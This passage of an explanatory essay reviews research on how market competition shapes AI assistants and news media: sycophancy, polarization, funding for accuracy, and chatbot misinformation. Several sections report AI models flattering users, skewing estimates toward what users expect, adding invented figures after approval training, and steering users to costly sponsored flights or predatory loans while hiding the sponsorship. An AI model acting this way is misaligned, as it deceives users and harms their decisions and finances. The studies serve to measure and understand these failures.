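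*Sycophantic chatbots cause delusional spiraling, even in ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to show that a chatbot that keeps validating what a user says can draw even an ideal reasoner into false confidence. For example, suppose ten studies have tested a diet and five found a benefit. A hopeful user who starts at 50 per cent confidence asks an assistant about the diet and hears about four of the five successes. If a success from a randomly chosen study would double the odds that the diet works, and a failure would halve them, the user's confidence rises to 94 per cent. A sceptical user with the same starting confidence hears about four of the failures and drops to 6 per cent. Both users hear only real results and calculate correctly, but they wrongly assume that the assistant chose the studies at random.

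Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seem to have mostly avoided this trap, at least in short conversations about decisions that few people feel strongly about. Their results don't establish what happens when someone returns to the same grievance or theory every night for months. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy may do more harm on matters tied to people's identity, such as politics.

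### Is the market making it worse?

Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for signs that competition was pushing companies towards more flattery. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing points, which looks like the slant that newspapers share when their readers are like-minded. But sycophancy showed no upward trend since 2024, and no model was as sycophantic as the version they had designed to be sycophantic.

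Users rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. Their preference for the newer GPT-5.2 over GPT-4o was larger, at 5.6 points. These results fit with Cheng's if people dislike an assistant that condemns them, like one that is mildly on their side, and gain nothing from outright fawning. In that case, companies may have little to gain from making a mildly supportive assistant either more sycophantic or neutral.

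Companies sometimes misjudge where that point lies. Cheng and Reshidi (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* that OpenAI withdrew an update in 2025 and said the update was sycophantic partly because the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback such as thumbs-up ratings.

### Checking only the surprises

Cheng and Reshidi argue that assistants might learn to agree with users even if nobody rewarded agreement. In their example, a company advertises how well its model does in one area, such as graduate-level mathematics. A user with a legal question doesn't know whether the model is as good at law, so she judges it by its answer. The company wants the model to look as reliable on legal questions as it does in the advertisements.

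Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspapers would agree with such a reader, but Cheng and Reshidi find the reverse when the answer is an estimate rather than a choice between two possibilities. Suppose a user expects a renovation to cost $100,000, and the model's raw evidence points to $140,000. A very reliable model would give its evidence heavy weight and answer $136,000. A less reliable one should stay closer to the user's expectation and answer $120,000. But an answer further from that expectation makes a model look more reliable, so the weaker model gains by exaggerating, for example by answering $130,000.

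In this model, the AI benefits from some distortion however the user decides what to check. If she checks every answer equally often, it exaggerates less but never stops. If she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, some of the answers that serve it best become sycophantic, meaning closer to her expectation than its own evidence warrants. It might now answer $112,000, because she is less likely to check that figure.

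The theory predicts that sycophancy disappears where the model is as good as advertised and where it knows almost nothing. It becomes widespread when the advertised reliability is very high and the model's knowledge of the user's topic falls well short of it. If that is right, excellent results in mathematics could make an assistant more likely to humour people about their legal disputes. The result depends on how people check answers in practice. Cheng and Reshidi offer no data on this, though most people will recognise the habit of looking up only what surprises them.

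### Whether users punish error

A company has less reason to distort its answers if it loses users when it makes mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that people discount a bad adviser if they learn the right answers, but hardly do so otherwise.

People can notice an adviser's errors and still follow its advice. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, participants rated an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row as wrong more often than one that had been right four times in a row. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, the inaccurate adviser still persuaded 89 per cent of them, compared with 90 per cent for the accurate one.

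Even after feedback, participants still placed a lot of unearned trust in advisers. In the first experiment, participants learned that an adviser had been wrong four times out of four and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. It still persuaded 61 per cent of them to change their answer to a question they were unsure about. People with no answer of their own may feel that a poor adviser is better than none.

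Partial failure can also make an AI less persuasive, though. In the fourth experiment, where participants got feedback, an AI that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded 90 per cent of people in the fifth conversation. One that had been right in only two persuaded 55 per cent. Real assistants are more likely to be right half the time on a hard topic than wrong every time, so this comparison is the more encouraging one for anyone who hopes users will discipline providers.

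High initial trust in the incumbent also makes it harder for a new company to compete on accuracy, since users won't see the incumbent's mistakes unless someone points them out.

The participants could ignore their adviser but not replace it. When switching to a rival is easy, users who catch an error might leave sooner, but they might also leave an accurate assistant that keeps contradicting them. The participants also earned nothing for right answers and took part in a single sitting, so people with money at stake and months of experience may judge better.

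### Where the answer comes back quickly

One objection is that people don't use assistants only for comfort. A programmer wants code that runs, an accountant wants the right total, and a patient wants to get well. These users pay for correct answers, so a company whose assistant flattered them into making mistakes would lose their business.

Some evidence suggests that much of the demand for AI is demand for information. When Conlon and Schwardmann let people choose which decisions to discuss with a chatbot, participants were more likely to ask for help with complex decisions and those with a correct answer, and less likely to ask about moral ones. They also enjoyed the conversations more when they had wanted the help.

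Users who want correct answers push a provider to be accurate only if they find out whether its answers were correct. How soon and how clearly they find out varies a lot.

| Question | When the user finds out | What can hide an error |
|---|---|---|
| Does this code run? | Within seconds | A security flaw can go unnoticed for years |
| Is this spreadsheet total right? | When somebody checks it | Nobody may check |
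| Will this remedy cure my cold? | Within days | Most colds clear up anyway |
| Can I deduct this expense from my tax? | Months or years later | The tax office may never look |
| Would this policy reduce crime? | Years later, if ever | Many other things change too |

Code is the best case, because a faulty program crashes whatever the user hoped to hear. Even there, users get feedback only on what they test. A programmer who asks whether a design is sound, rather than whether the code runs, is again asking for an opinion.

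Judging health advice by its results is much harder than it looks. If 90 of every 100 colds clear up within ten days whatever people do, an assistant that recommends a useless remedy for 100 colds will appear to succeed 90 times. A doctor who treats hundreds of patients can compare those who took the remedy with those who didn't, but a single patient can't. Financial and career advice has the same problem. A job application might be rejected because of the assistant's writing, the applicant or the job market.

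Large customers can test an assistant's accuracy more easily than individuals can. Before buying one, a hospital or law firm can try several assistants on old cases whose outcomes it already knows. This gives it prompt feedback even on questions that normally take years to settle. A voter has no comparable way to test what an assistant says about tax policy.

Accuracy that companies build for programmers might still help voters, since many of them use the same assistants. An assistant that has learned to check its sources may do so on any subject. But a company can also train its model to be strict about code and accommodating about everything else. Cheng and Reshidi cite a finding that when a user claims expertise, models are more likely to accept a wrong answer about international law than one about elementary mathematics. This may be because models know more mathematics. Either way, someone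 who trusts an assistant because its code always works has little reason to expect it to be more accommodating on other subjects.

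## Whether more providers divide the public

Competition can divide people even when nobody wants flattery and every source is honest. People care about different things, so sources that compete to serve each of them well will tell them about different things. Each person may then know more about what matters to her but agree less with others about what to do.

### Better news, worse decisions

*Media Competition and Social Disagreement* (Perego and Yuksel, 2021) formalizes this argument. In its model, firms sell news about a proposed policy to people who then approve or reject it. Some aspects of the policy matter equally to everyone, such as whether a healthcare bill improves the quality of care. People weigh other aspects differently, such as how much the bill redistributes. The firms have no political aims, and the readers reason correctly. Each reader uses only one firm, and a firm that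 covers one aspect more must cover the others less. The policy's chance of passing equals the share of people who approve it.

In an invented example, half the voters affected by a bill are parents and half are retired. Both groups care about hospital care. Parents also care about children's clinics, and retired people about drug prices. The bill has a one in six chance of improving hospital care, which is worth 6 to each voter, and a one in six chance of doing equal harm. Otherwise, hospital care stays the same. The bill is equally likely to make clinics better or worse, which matters by 3 to each parent, and the same is true of drug prices for each retired person. A newspaper can afford to investigate only one of the three subjects.

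If a reader's vote decided the outcome, news about hospitals would be worth 1 to her on average (a one-in-six chance of gaining 6). News about clinics would be worth 1.5 to a parent and nothing to a retired person. A single newspaper therefore does best by covering hospitals, which interest everyone. When more papers enter, they can win readers by covering clinics or drug prices instead, and once two papers cover each of these subjects, competition lowers the price. Every reader then gets more useful news for less money.

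| | One paper, on hospitals | Specialised papers | Voters know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes that match the voter's own interest | 67% | 83% | 100% |
| Chance that a parent and a retired person vote alike | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Bill's chance of passing if it improves hospital care | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Average benefit to each voter from the outcome | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

With specialised papers, people vote in their own interest more often, yet the average voter is worse off because other people's votes also affect her. When everyone read about hospitals, each stranger's vote did a parent as much good as her own. Now other parents' votes do her more good than before, but retired people's votes are no better for her than coin tosses. A bill that improves hospital care now passes only half the time, even though it would leave everyone better off whatever it did to clinics and drug prices.

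Cheaper news cannot make up for her loss of 0.25. With 1,000 voters, each has a thousandth of the influence, so the hospital paper was worth only 0.001 to her, and that is the most she can save.

In Perego and Yuksel's full model, firms shift their coverage gradually and never stop covering the common subject. Their formulas imply that going from one firm to an unlimited number makes each person's news 41 per cent more useful to her. The average correlation between two people's opinions falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and in a large society the benefit each person gets from the policy falls by 29 per cent. They prove that each additional firm lowers people's expected welfare in any society of at least 22 people.

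The result depends on information being scarce. If competition leads people to learn much more in total, it can leave them better off, as the last column of the table suggests. Letting readers divide a fixed amount of reading time among several firms does not solve the problem, because they choose a mix even closer to their own concerns. The loss is smaller when people's concerns are more alike. Perego and Yuksel also leave out conversation. A parent and a retired person who talked would each learn something, though in this example neither would hear about hospitals.

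As the number of firms grows, the model approaches what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called the "Daily Me", news made to fit one person. AI assistants already come close to this. An assistant isn't limited by a small newsroom, so it could easily tell the parent about both clinics and hospitals. But her attention is still limited, and she chooses the questions. If she asks only about clinics, an excellent answer about clinics leaves her as uninformed about hospitals as the specialised newspaper did. She would benefit more if the assistant added a sentence about hospital care without being asked.

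Perego and Yuksel cite survey evidence that supporters of different parties know different political facts. This fits their account but doesn't show that more firms cause the difference. A better test would look at places where the number of sources changed.

### Newspapers that opened and closed

American newspapers provide thousands of such changes. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2011) follows daily papers from 1869 to 2004 and focuses on the years up to 1928, when people had few other sources of political news. It compares counties where a paper opened or closed with other counties in the same state and year.

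In the working-paper version of the study, one more newspaper raised turnout in presidential elections by 0.3 percentage points. The first newspaper in a market raised it by 1.0 point, and later ones by much less. These figures would make sense if reading any newspaper made a person about 4 points more likely to vote, and a second newspaper mattered mainly when it reached people who read none. Turnout did not change significantly when commercial, legal and other non-political newspapers opened, which suggests the effect wasn't simply due to newspapers opening in growing towns.

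When a Republican paper opened or closed, the Republican share of the presidential vote hardly changed, and the data rule out an effect of more than half a percentage point. Gentzkow and colleagues suggest that readers discounted papers that openly declared a party, or that papers chose the party their readers already supported.

This is reassuring only about votes. A Republican and a Democratic newspaper could each have made their readers more certain and more hostile without changing anyone's vote, and county vote totals would not show it. The study also didn't measure what readers knew.

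Evidence from Italy is more favourable to having several newspapers. In *Meet the Press*, Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio (2014) studied medium-sized and large cities between 1993 and 2010. New newspapers raised turnout in municipal elections and made city governments more efficient, and these benefits were not limited to the first newspaper in a city. Efficient government is close to what Perego and Yuksel mean by a common interest, so this result counts against a general rule that more firms make collective decisions worse. However, local newspapers may have less room to specialise than national ones because they all cover the same city hall.

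### Three channels with much the same news

Broadcast television gave Americans a new medium with very little variety. The average market had three stations in 1965, and the three big networks, ABC, CBS and NBC, offered similar, middle-of-the-road programmes. *Media and Polarization* (Campante and Hojman, 2010) uses the fact that television reached some counties years before others, partly because the Second World War and then a freeze on new licences delayed many stations.

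They measured polarization among politicians by how far the ideological position of a county's representative in Congress was from the national average. Two decades of television reduced this distance by about one standard deviation, a large effect.

Two explanations are plausible. Similar programmes may have drawn viewers' opinions together, so that politicians followed them to the centre. Or television, which takes less effort than a newspaper, may have brought uninterested and mostly moderate people into the electorate. If new voters were the main cause, the effect should have been greatest in poorer and less educated counties, where newspapers had been hardest to use, but it was smaller there. Turnout also fell where television arrived, according to the published version of 2013, which again points to changed opinions rather than new voters.

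Exposure to radio stations that belonged to national networks was correlated with less extreme representatives, but exposure to independent local stations was not. This doesn't establish cause, but it suggests that hearing the same programmes as everyone else made the difference.

So less variety probably did reduce division, but it did not coincide with a better-informed public. *Matthew Gentzkow, Winner of the 2014 Clark Medal* (Shleifer, 2015) describes research by Gentzkow in which television's arrival coincided with sharp drops in newspaper reading, radio listening and political knowledge. Television accounts for between a quarter and a half of the fall in turnout since the 1950s. The declines were largest in midterm congressional elections, which newspapers covered extensively and television hardly at all.

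How newspapers paid for local reporting helps explain this. As Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson describe in *Media Competition and News Diets*, local papers sold their own stories in a bundle with national news from wire services. Television concentrated on national news at first, which threatened sales of the bundle. A household that gave up its paper for the evening news gained a source it shared with the whole country but may have lost its only source of news about its own representative.

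### Fox News and the return of variety

Cable television made room for channels with a distinct political outlook. Fox News began broadcasting in October 1996, and by 2000 about a fifth of American towns with cable could receive it. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared votes in 9,256 towns and found that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. It also raised the Republican vote in Senate races, including ones it barely covered, so it seems to have changed viewers' general outlook as well as their opinion of George W. Bush.

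The estimate has since come down. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40 per cent of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox News on cable actually had it. With better data, the same method gives an effect of 0.26 to 0.36 points.

Martin and Yurukoglu's own method uses channel numbers. People watch a channel more when it is number 25 than when it is number 65, and cable companies had assigned the numbers fairly haphazardly. The table shows their estimates of how much lower the Republican vote would have been without Fox News.

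| Presidential election | Estimated loss without Fox News (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.46 |
| 2004 | 3.59 |
| 2008 | 6.34 |

The effect grew because more people watched and the channel became more conservative. The later figures depend heavily on a model of how viewers' opinions build up over the years, so they deserve less confidence than the figure for 2000, which is close to DellaVigna and Kaplan's corrected range.

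Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that cable news also increased opinion polarization by about as much as a long-running national survey recorded over a decade, although the increase was fairly small in absolute terms. A slightly conservative viewer prefers Fox News, becomes more conservative by watching it, and then likes it even more. This feedback requires some taste for like-minded news, but demand doesn't fully explain the channel's position. A much more centrist Fox News would have attracted more viewers, so the channel seems to have chosen its position partly to persuade.

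Rival channels may divide their viewers and still limit how far any one channel can swing an election. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News changed votes less in towns with more cable channels, and Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that cable news could influence elections far more if ownership were concentrated. People can therefore reasonably disagree about whether such a market is good, depending on whether they worry more about a dominant persuader or a divided public.

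### Four weeks without Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for four weeks shortly before the 2018 midterm elections. Afterwards, their political views were less polarized, and they knew less about the news.

People knew less and their opinions became less polarized, as had happened when television displaced newspapers. Perego and Yuksel's theory predicts this pattern when people lose news that suits their own interests. But the experiment removed one very large source, Facebook, and did not vary the number of competing sources. It also doesn't show that the facts people missed had divided them. Facebook also carries arguments and insults, which a person could in principle avoid while still getting the news.

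### What people gave up, and who was listening

Much of the difference between these cases comes from what each medium replaced. The first daily newspaper in a county had few competitors for people's attention to politics, so most of what it reported added to what they knew. Television took time from newspapers, which had covered politics in more depth. The people who left Facebook did not replace it with an equally informative source. An AI assistant could have any of these effects. It might inform someone who had followed no news, but narrow the knowledge of someone who used to read a whole newspaper.

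The number of sources people share also matters. In DellaVigna and Kaplan's audience data from 2000 and 2001, 62 per cent of people who had watched Fox News in the past week had also watched CNN, compared with 28 per cent of everyone else. Early studies of online news found a similar overlap. Shleifer reports that the average conservative's online news source was about as conservative as USA Today's website, and the average liberal's was about as liberal as CNN's. People who share some sources can still disagree, but they are less likely than the one-source readers in Perego and Yuksel's model to have entirely separate sets of facts.

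The effect of a partisan source on people depends on whether they would have chosen it. For *Media Measurement Matters*, Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues recruited 3,513 American adults in 2018, most of whom let the researchers track their web browsing. Some participants chose what to read, while the researchers randomly assigned the rest articles from Fox News, the liberal channel MSNBC or the Food Network.

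Both political channels persuaded people who generally preferred entertainment to news. People whose browsing was already one-sided changed their minds little, and mostly in response to articles from their own side. The survey answers were more encouraging, since people who said they preferred partisan news seemed open to persuasion by the other side. But people often misreport what they read, so the browsing data are probably more reliable for those with the most one-sided habits.

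The most persuadable people are those who seldom seek out politics. A cable channel reaches them only if they tune in, but a campaign's chatbot can text them uninvited. If only one side contacts them, opinion may shift in its favour. If each side contacts a different group, the groups' opinions may diverge.

### Rulers who choose how divided people are

In all these cases, division was mostly a side effect of attracting an audience. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) asks what would happen if those in power could choose how divided the public is. In this model, polarization means how evenly opinion is split over a policy, so it is greatest at 50–50 and least when everyone agrees.

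A governing elite needs the support of at least half the public to carry out a policy. It can change people's opinions, but the cost rises faster than the size of the shift, so one large shift costs more than two shifts half its size. The elite also knows that it may want a different policy later.

Suppose that moving support by x percentage points costs x²/100, so 10 points cost 1 and 20 points cost 4. Getting the policy it wants is worth 4 to the government in any year. Support for a tariff is at 60 per cent, and the government wants the tariff this year. It has an even chance of wanting to abolish the tariff next year, when it would have to spend 1 to bring support down to 50 per cent. If it does nothing now, its expected cost is therefore 0.5. If it instead lowers support to 57 per cent now, it spends 0.09 this year and has an expected cost of about 0.25 next year, or 0.34 in total. The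 government therefore does better by weakening support for a policy it currently wants.

Kunievsky proves that a single elite never pushes public opinion away from an even split and often pushes it towards one. It does so because changing the majority view costs little when the public is evenly divided. When AI makes persuasion cheaper, the elite moves opinion towards an even split faster.

A rival changes the calculation, because if one side can reverse public opinion cheaply, so can the other. Suppose two parties alternate in office and always want opposite policies. Support for the tariff is at 65 per cent, and the party in power wants the tariff this year. If it leaves support there, its rival can spend 2.25 next year to lower support to 50 per cent, and gain 4 by abolishing the tariff. If the party first raises support to 70 per cent, the rival would have to spend 4 to gain 4, so it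 leaves the tariff in place. Raising support costs the party only 0.25, and because there is an even chance that it will still want the tariff next year, the protection is worth 2 on average.

The table shows what happens in this example as persuasion gets cheaper for both parties.

| Cost of moving support 10 points | Support at which the rival gives up | Cost of reaching it from 65% | The governing party's best choice |
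|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.25 | Raise support to 70% |
| 0.25 | 90% | 1.56 | Raise support to 90% |
| 0.10 | None | Not possible | Leave support at 65% |

When persuasion becomes somewhat cheaper, the public becomes more united, because the governing party needs a larger majority to be safe. When persuasion is very cheap, no majority is safe, so the party stops trying to protect one, and Kunievsky's numerical solutions for a long series of alternating governments end up near an even split. Cheaper AI persuasion can therefore raise or lower polarization, depending on how cheap it becomes, where opinion starts and how much the parties care about winning.

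In the model, only the party in power can persuade anyone, so it applies better to parties that take turns in government than to campaigns texting the same voters in the same month. Kunievsky also doesn't test the model against data. The model includes preferences but no true or false beliefs, so we can't use it to judge whether the public is well informed.

In the model, opinion also stays where the last government left it, but most of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded within a month. A party that used AI to raise support from 65 to 90 per cent might lose most of the gain before its rival took office, unless it kept paying to maintain that support. A protective majority is therefore much more expensive than it appears in the table.

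## Whether competition pays for accuracy

Accurate information costs money because somebody has to interview witnesses, read council minutes and test a chatbot's answers. Competition gives firms a reason to pay for this work by rewarding whoever is first and right, since readers can leave a worse source for a better one. But it also weakens that incentive by dividing the revenue among more firms, while the cost of checking a story stays the same however few people read it.

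Suppose a town's readers are worth 100 in total to its newspapers, and careful checking costs a paper 8. Checking raises revenue by only 5 per cent for a paper with no rivals, because its readers have no other local paper to read, but by 30 per cent for a paper with rivals.

| Papers in the town | Revenue of each | Gain from checking | Worth a cost of 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | No |
| 2 | 50 | 15 | Yes |
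| 3 | 33 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | 25 | 7.5 | No |

In a town worth 200, checking would pay with up to seven papers, so market size matters as much as the number of competitors. A company with a popular AI assistant can spread the cost of accuracy over millions of users, so it is less threatened by a divided market than a local newspaper is. But its answers often depend on local newspapers' reporting.

### When a second newspaper arrives

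Cagé (2017), in *Lessons from new evidence on the consequences of increased media competition*, describes research on what can happen when newspapers divide a small market. She studied 287 French local dailies between 1944 and 2014, comparing counties where a newspaper opened with similar counties where none did.

When a newspaper entered a county, the circulation of existing newspapers fell by nearly 20 per cent and their revenue by 38 to 43 per cent. The existing newspapers then employed 19 to 35 per cent fewer journalists, which would be 11 to 21 people in an average newsroom of 59. The entrant hired some of them, but the county still had roughly the same number of journalists, who now worked for more newspapers and often covered the same events.

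In data from 2005 to 2012, an additional newspaper also reduced the amount of hard news in each paper by 25 to 32 per cent. Turnout in mayoral elections fell by about 0.3 percentage points.

American newspapers had the opposite effect. Gentzkow and colleagues found that, before 1928, an additional paper raised turnout in presidential elections by 0.3 percentage points. A likely reason for the difference is that many of the new American papers reached people who had read none, whereas the French ones mostly took readers from existing papers. The published French study, *Media competition, information provision and political participation* (Cagé, 2019), found that effects in recent decades were stronger in counties with more uniform populations and small in more diverse ones. A new paper can serve neglected readers in a diverse county, but in a uniform one it has to compete for the same readers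 as existing papers.

Duplicated reporting has some value. Two reporters at the same council meeting can catch each other's mistakes, and a mayor who wants to suppress a story has to silence both. Cagé does not recommend less competition. She suggests, among other things, that rival papers share their business operations, which would save money without merging the newsrooms.

### Competition for the money alone

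Newspapers can also lose the revenue that pays for reporting to a competitor that publishes no news. Classified advertisements for flats, jobs and used cars brought in 40 per cent of American newspapers' advertising revenue in 2000. The website Craigslist ran most of these advertisements free. Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2021), in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, used the fact that it opened in different places at different times to measure Craigslist's effect on more than 1,500 newspapers between 1995 and 2010.

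After Craigslist arrived, local papers cut about 6 per cent of their jobs. Papers that had relied heavily on classified advertisements cut 14 per cent. Editors who covered politics were especially likely to lose their jobs, while few sport and entertainment editors did. Coverage of local members of Congress fell by about 30 per cent in the affected papers, but coverage of national party leaders did not fall.

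People who stopped reading these newspapers did not turn to other news. Turnout stayed about the same, but voters became less likely to split their votes between parties, and ideologically extreme candidates did better. Djourelova and colleagues think voters who know little about local politicians rely more on party labels.

The number of newspapers did not change significantly, so counting outlets alone would not have revealed the damage. AI assistants could harm newspapers in a similar way, and perhaps more severely, because Craigslist took only their advertisements, while an assistant that summarises articles may also draw away their readers.

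### Training on whatever wins

Even a firm that cannot afford to check facts can afford to find out what audiences like. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou use the title phrase to mean competitive success that an AI model achieves by behaving worse. They tested two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, each with about eight billion weights.

The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. A model wrote two messages from each source, and 20 people simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments.

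Training made the models more successful with the simulated audience. Against their untrained versions, Llama won up to 56 per cent of contests in sales and 55 per cent in elections, and Qwen won up to 57.5 per cent on social media. An even contest would give 50 per cent. The next table shows how often messages contained each kind of bad behaviour before and after training with text feedback.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
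|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| "Disinformation" in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| "Disinformation" in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Most of the rates rose, but the best-known figures make the change look larger than it was. The 188.6 per cent increase in social media disinformation reported in the study's summary is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts. Llama's rate fell by 28.9 per cent, and the average of the two models rose from about 4.7 to 5.2 per cent.

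The summary also pairs some figures that come from different models or training methods. The 4.9 per cent gain in vote share is Llama's, but the 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation paired with it is Qwen's. For sales, the 6.3 per cent gain and the 14 per cent rise in deception are both Llama's, but they come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain raised deception by only 5.7 per cent.

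"Disinformation" here means any number that does not appear in the source text. One post said a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. That is a real error, but the measure would also count a true statistic the model learned elsewhere and miss a lie that contains no number.

The extra deception was also too rare to explain most of the models' gains. Llama's misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if each additional false pitch had turned an even contest into a certain win, Llama's success rate would have risen by less than 0.2 points, but it rose by almost 6. By the same calculation, deception explains at most 1.6 points of Qwen's 7.5-point gain on social media. The models must have won mainly through changes that these measures did not count as deceptive, such as livelier writing.

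El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and where they lived. In elections, the trained models won more often than before, but disinformation did not change on average, so inventing numbers was evidently not necessary for winning votes. Populist language and misrepresentation still rose.

The simulated people in both audiences saw two messages and nothing else, so they could not check any claims. A shopper who read that a watch case was made of silicone, for example, could not learn that the product description never mentioned silicone. None of the simulated people remembered earlier messages, and rivals could not point out false ones. The first audience also included some unusual voters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

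The study used real people only in its sales test. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained Llama's version 56 per cent of the time. They couldn't check the claims either. At Llama's rate of misrepresentation, only one or two of the 49 pitches would have contained any, so the result shows that people liked the new style, not that they rewarded deception.

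Training for approval can therefore make a model slightly less faithful to its sources, even when it is instructed to be faithful. This is a reasonable warning for any campaign that plans to train a chatbot on voters' reactions. But the experiment leaves out reputation, which is the main reason to expect competition to discourage deception. A shopper who receives a plastic case instead of a silicone one can return it and write a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might recognise and penalise invented claims. Voters have a harder time doing so, because they receive no product against which to check a candidate's statistics.

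### When a sponsor pays

AI providers can also earn money from companies that want to sell to their users. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* that OpenAI has begun to put advertisements in ChatGPT. They tested how 23 models behave when a sponsor's interests conflict with a user's.

In the main experiment, each model acted as a booking assistant and had to recommend one of two flights. The flight from a sponsoring airline cost almost twice as much as the other. The instructions encouraged the model to favour sponsors but did not require it to. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time.

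In another experiment, the user asked for a specific flight from an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes suggested a sponsored alternative, and many did not say that it was sponsored. The table compares four models across the two experiments.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when suggesting an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | About 37% |
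| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | About 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Of the four assistants, Claude was the least likely to recommend the sponsor's flight but the most likely to hide a sponsorship, while Grok was the most likely to recommend the flight and the least likely to hide a sponsorship. A customer who chose an assistant for its impartial recommendations would have got less disclosure, and vice versa. The rate of hiding the sponsorship averaged 65 per cent across all the models.

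Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. The models favoured sponsors through selection, flattering descriptions and omission, which an ordinary fact-check would miss. In a third set of tests, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsor's predatory loan 71 per cent of the time.

The researchers wrote these instructions themselves, so the results show how models respond to company pressure rather than how often companies apply it. Companies have since released newer models. But even when Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to consider only the customer's interests, the models often chose the expensive flight more than 90 per cent of the time.

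Users may be able to defend themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated a set of experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models and found that a request of roughly twenty words from the user removed the effect of sponsorship in all of them, except when the sponsored product was harmful. Making the request takes little effort, but people have to suspect a problem before they will do it.

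Careful customers protect careless ones in an ordinary shop because the shop has to charge everybody the same price. An assistant, however, can give each person a different answer. Wu and colleagues found that models recommended the sponsored flight 64 per cent of the time to users who seemed well off and 49 per cent of the time to users who seemed poor. An assistant that can guess who is rich could perhaps also guess who checks prices, and then careful customers would no longer protect careless ones.

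Advertising once helped American newspapers become independent of political parties, but their advertisers mostly bought space beside the news. A sponsor that can influence an AI's answer is more like a party that paid for a newspaper's loyalty. Competition could still help if a rival provider advertised that it took no such money and users could verify the claim.

### Have rival assistants become more accurate?

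NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. According to its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), chatbots repeated the false claim in 18 per cent of answers in August 2024 and 35 per cent in August 2025. By August 2025 the chatbots had also stopped declining to answer, which makes this a less clear case of accuracy falling in a competitive market. The table adds figures for July 2025 from NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

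| Month | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Rejected the false claim | False share of actual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Between the two Augusts, users got more false answers and more true ones. Whether this was an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with no answer. People may look elsewhere if they get no answer, but probably won't if they get a false one.

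Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that companies had made their chatbots answer more questions and given them web access. Competition is a plausible reason, since a user whose assistant won't answer can switch to one that will. But web access was useful in itself, so a monopolist might have added it too.

The choice of months also greatly affects the comparison. Comparing August 2024 with July 2025 would have shown a large improvement. The combined rate of false answers and non-answers was 40 per cent in June 2025, 25 per cent in July and 35 per cent in August, and the chatbots can't have changed that much from month to month. Each test uses few claims, so two or three difficult ones can change the rate. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested eleven chatbots on ten claims and found that they repeated false ones a little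 more than 28 per cent of the time. These figures show no steady trend.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with what people used before and found a more encouraging result. NPR and NewsGuard asked the six chatbots that Americans use most 30 questions about 15 falsehoods spread by Russia, China and Iran. Half of the questions assumed that the falsehood was true. The chatbots rejected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time.

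The chatbots also let falsehoods go unchallenged less often than search engines did, even though NPR counted a search as a failure only if every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. Google's summaries rejected the falsehood most of the time, but those of Microsoft's Bing usually failed to. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. That is a fair point about the overall error rate, but it matters less for comparing chatbots with search engines, because both were given the same questions.

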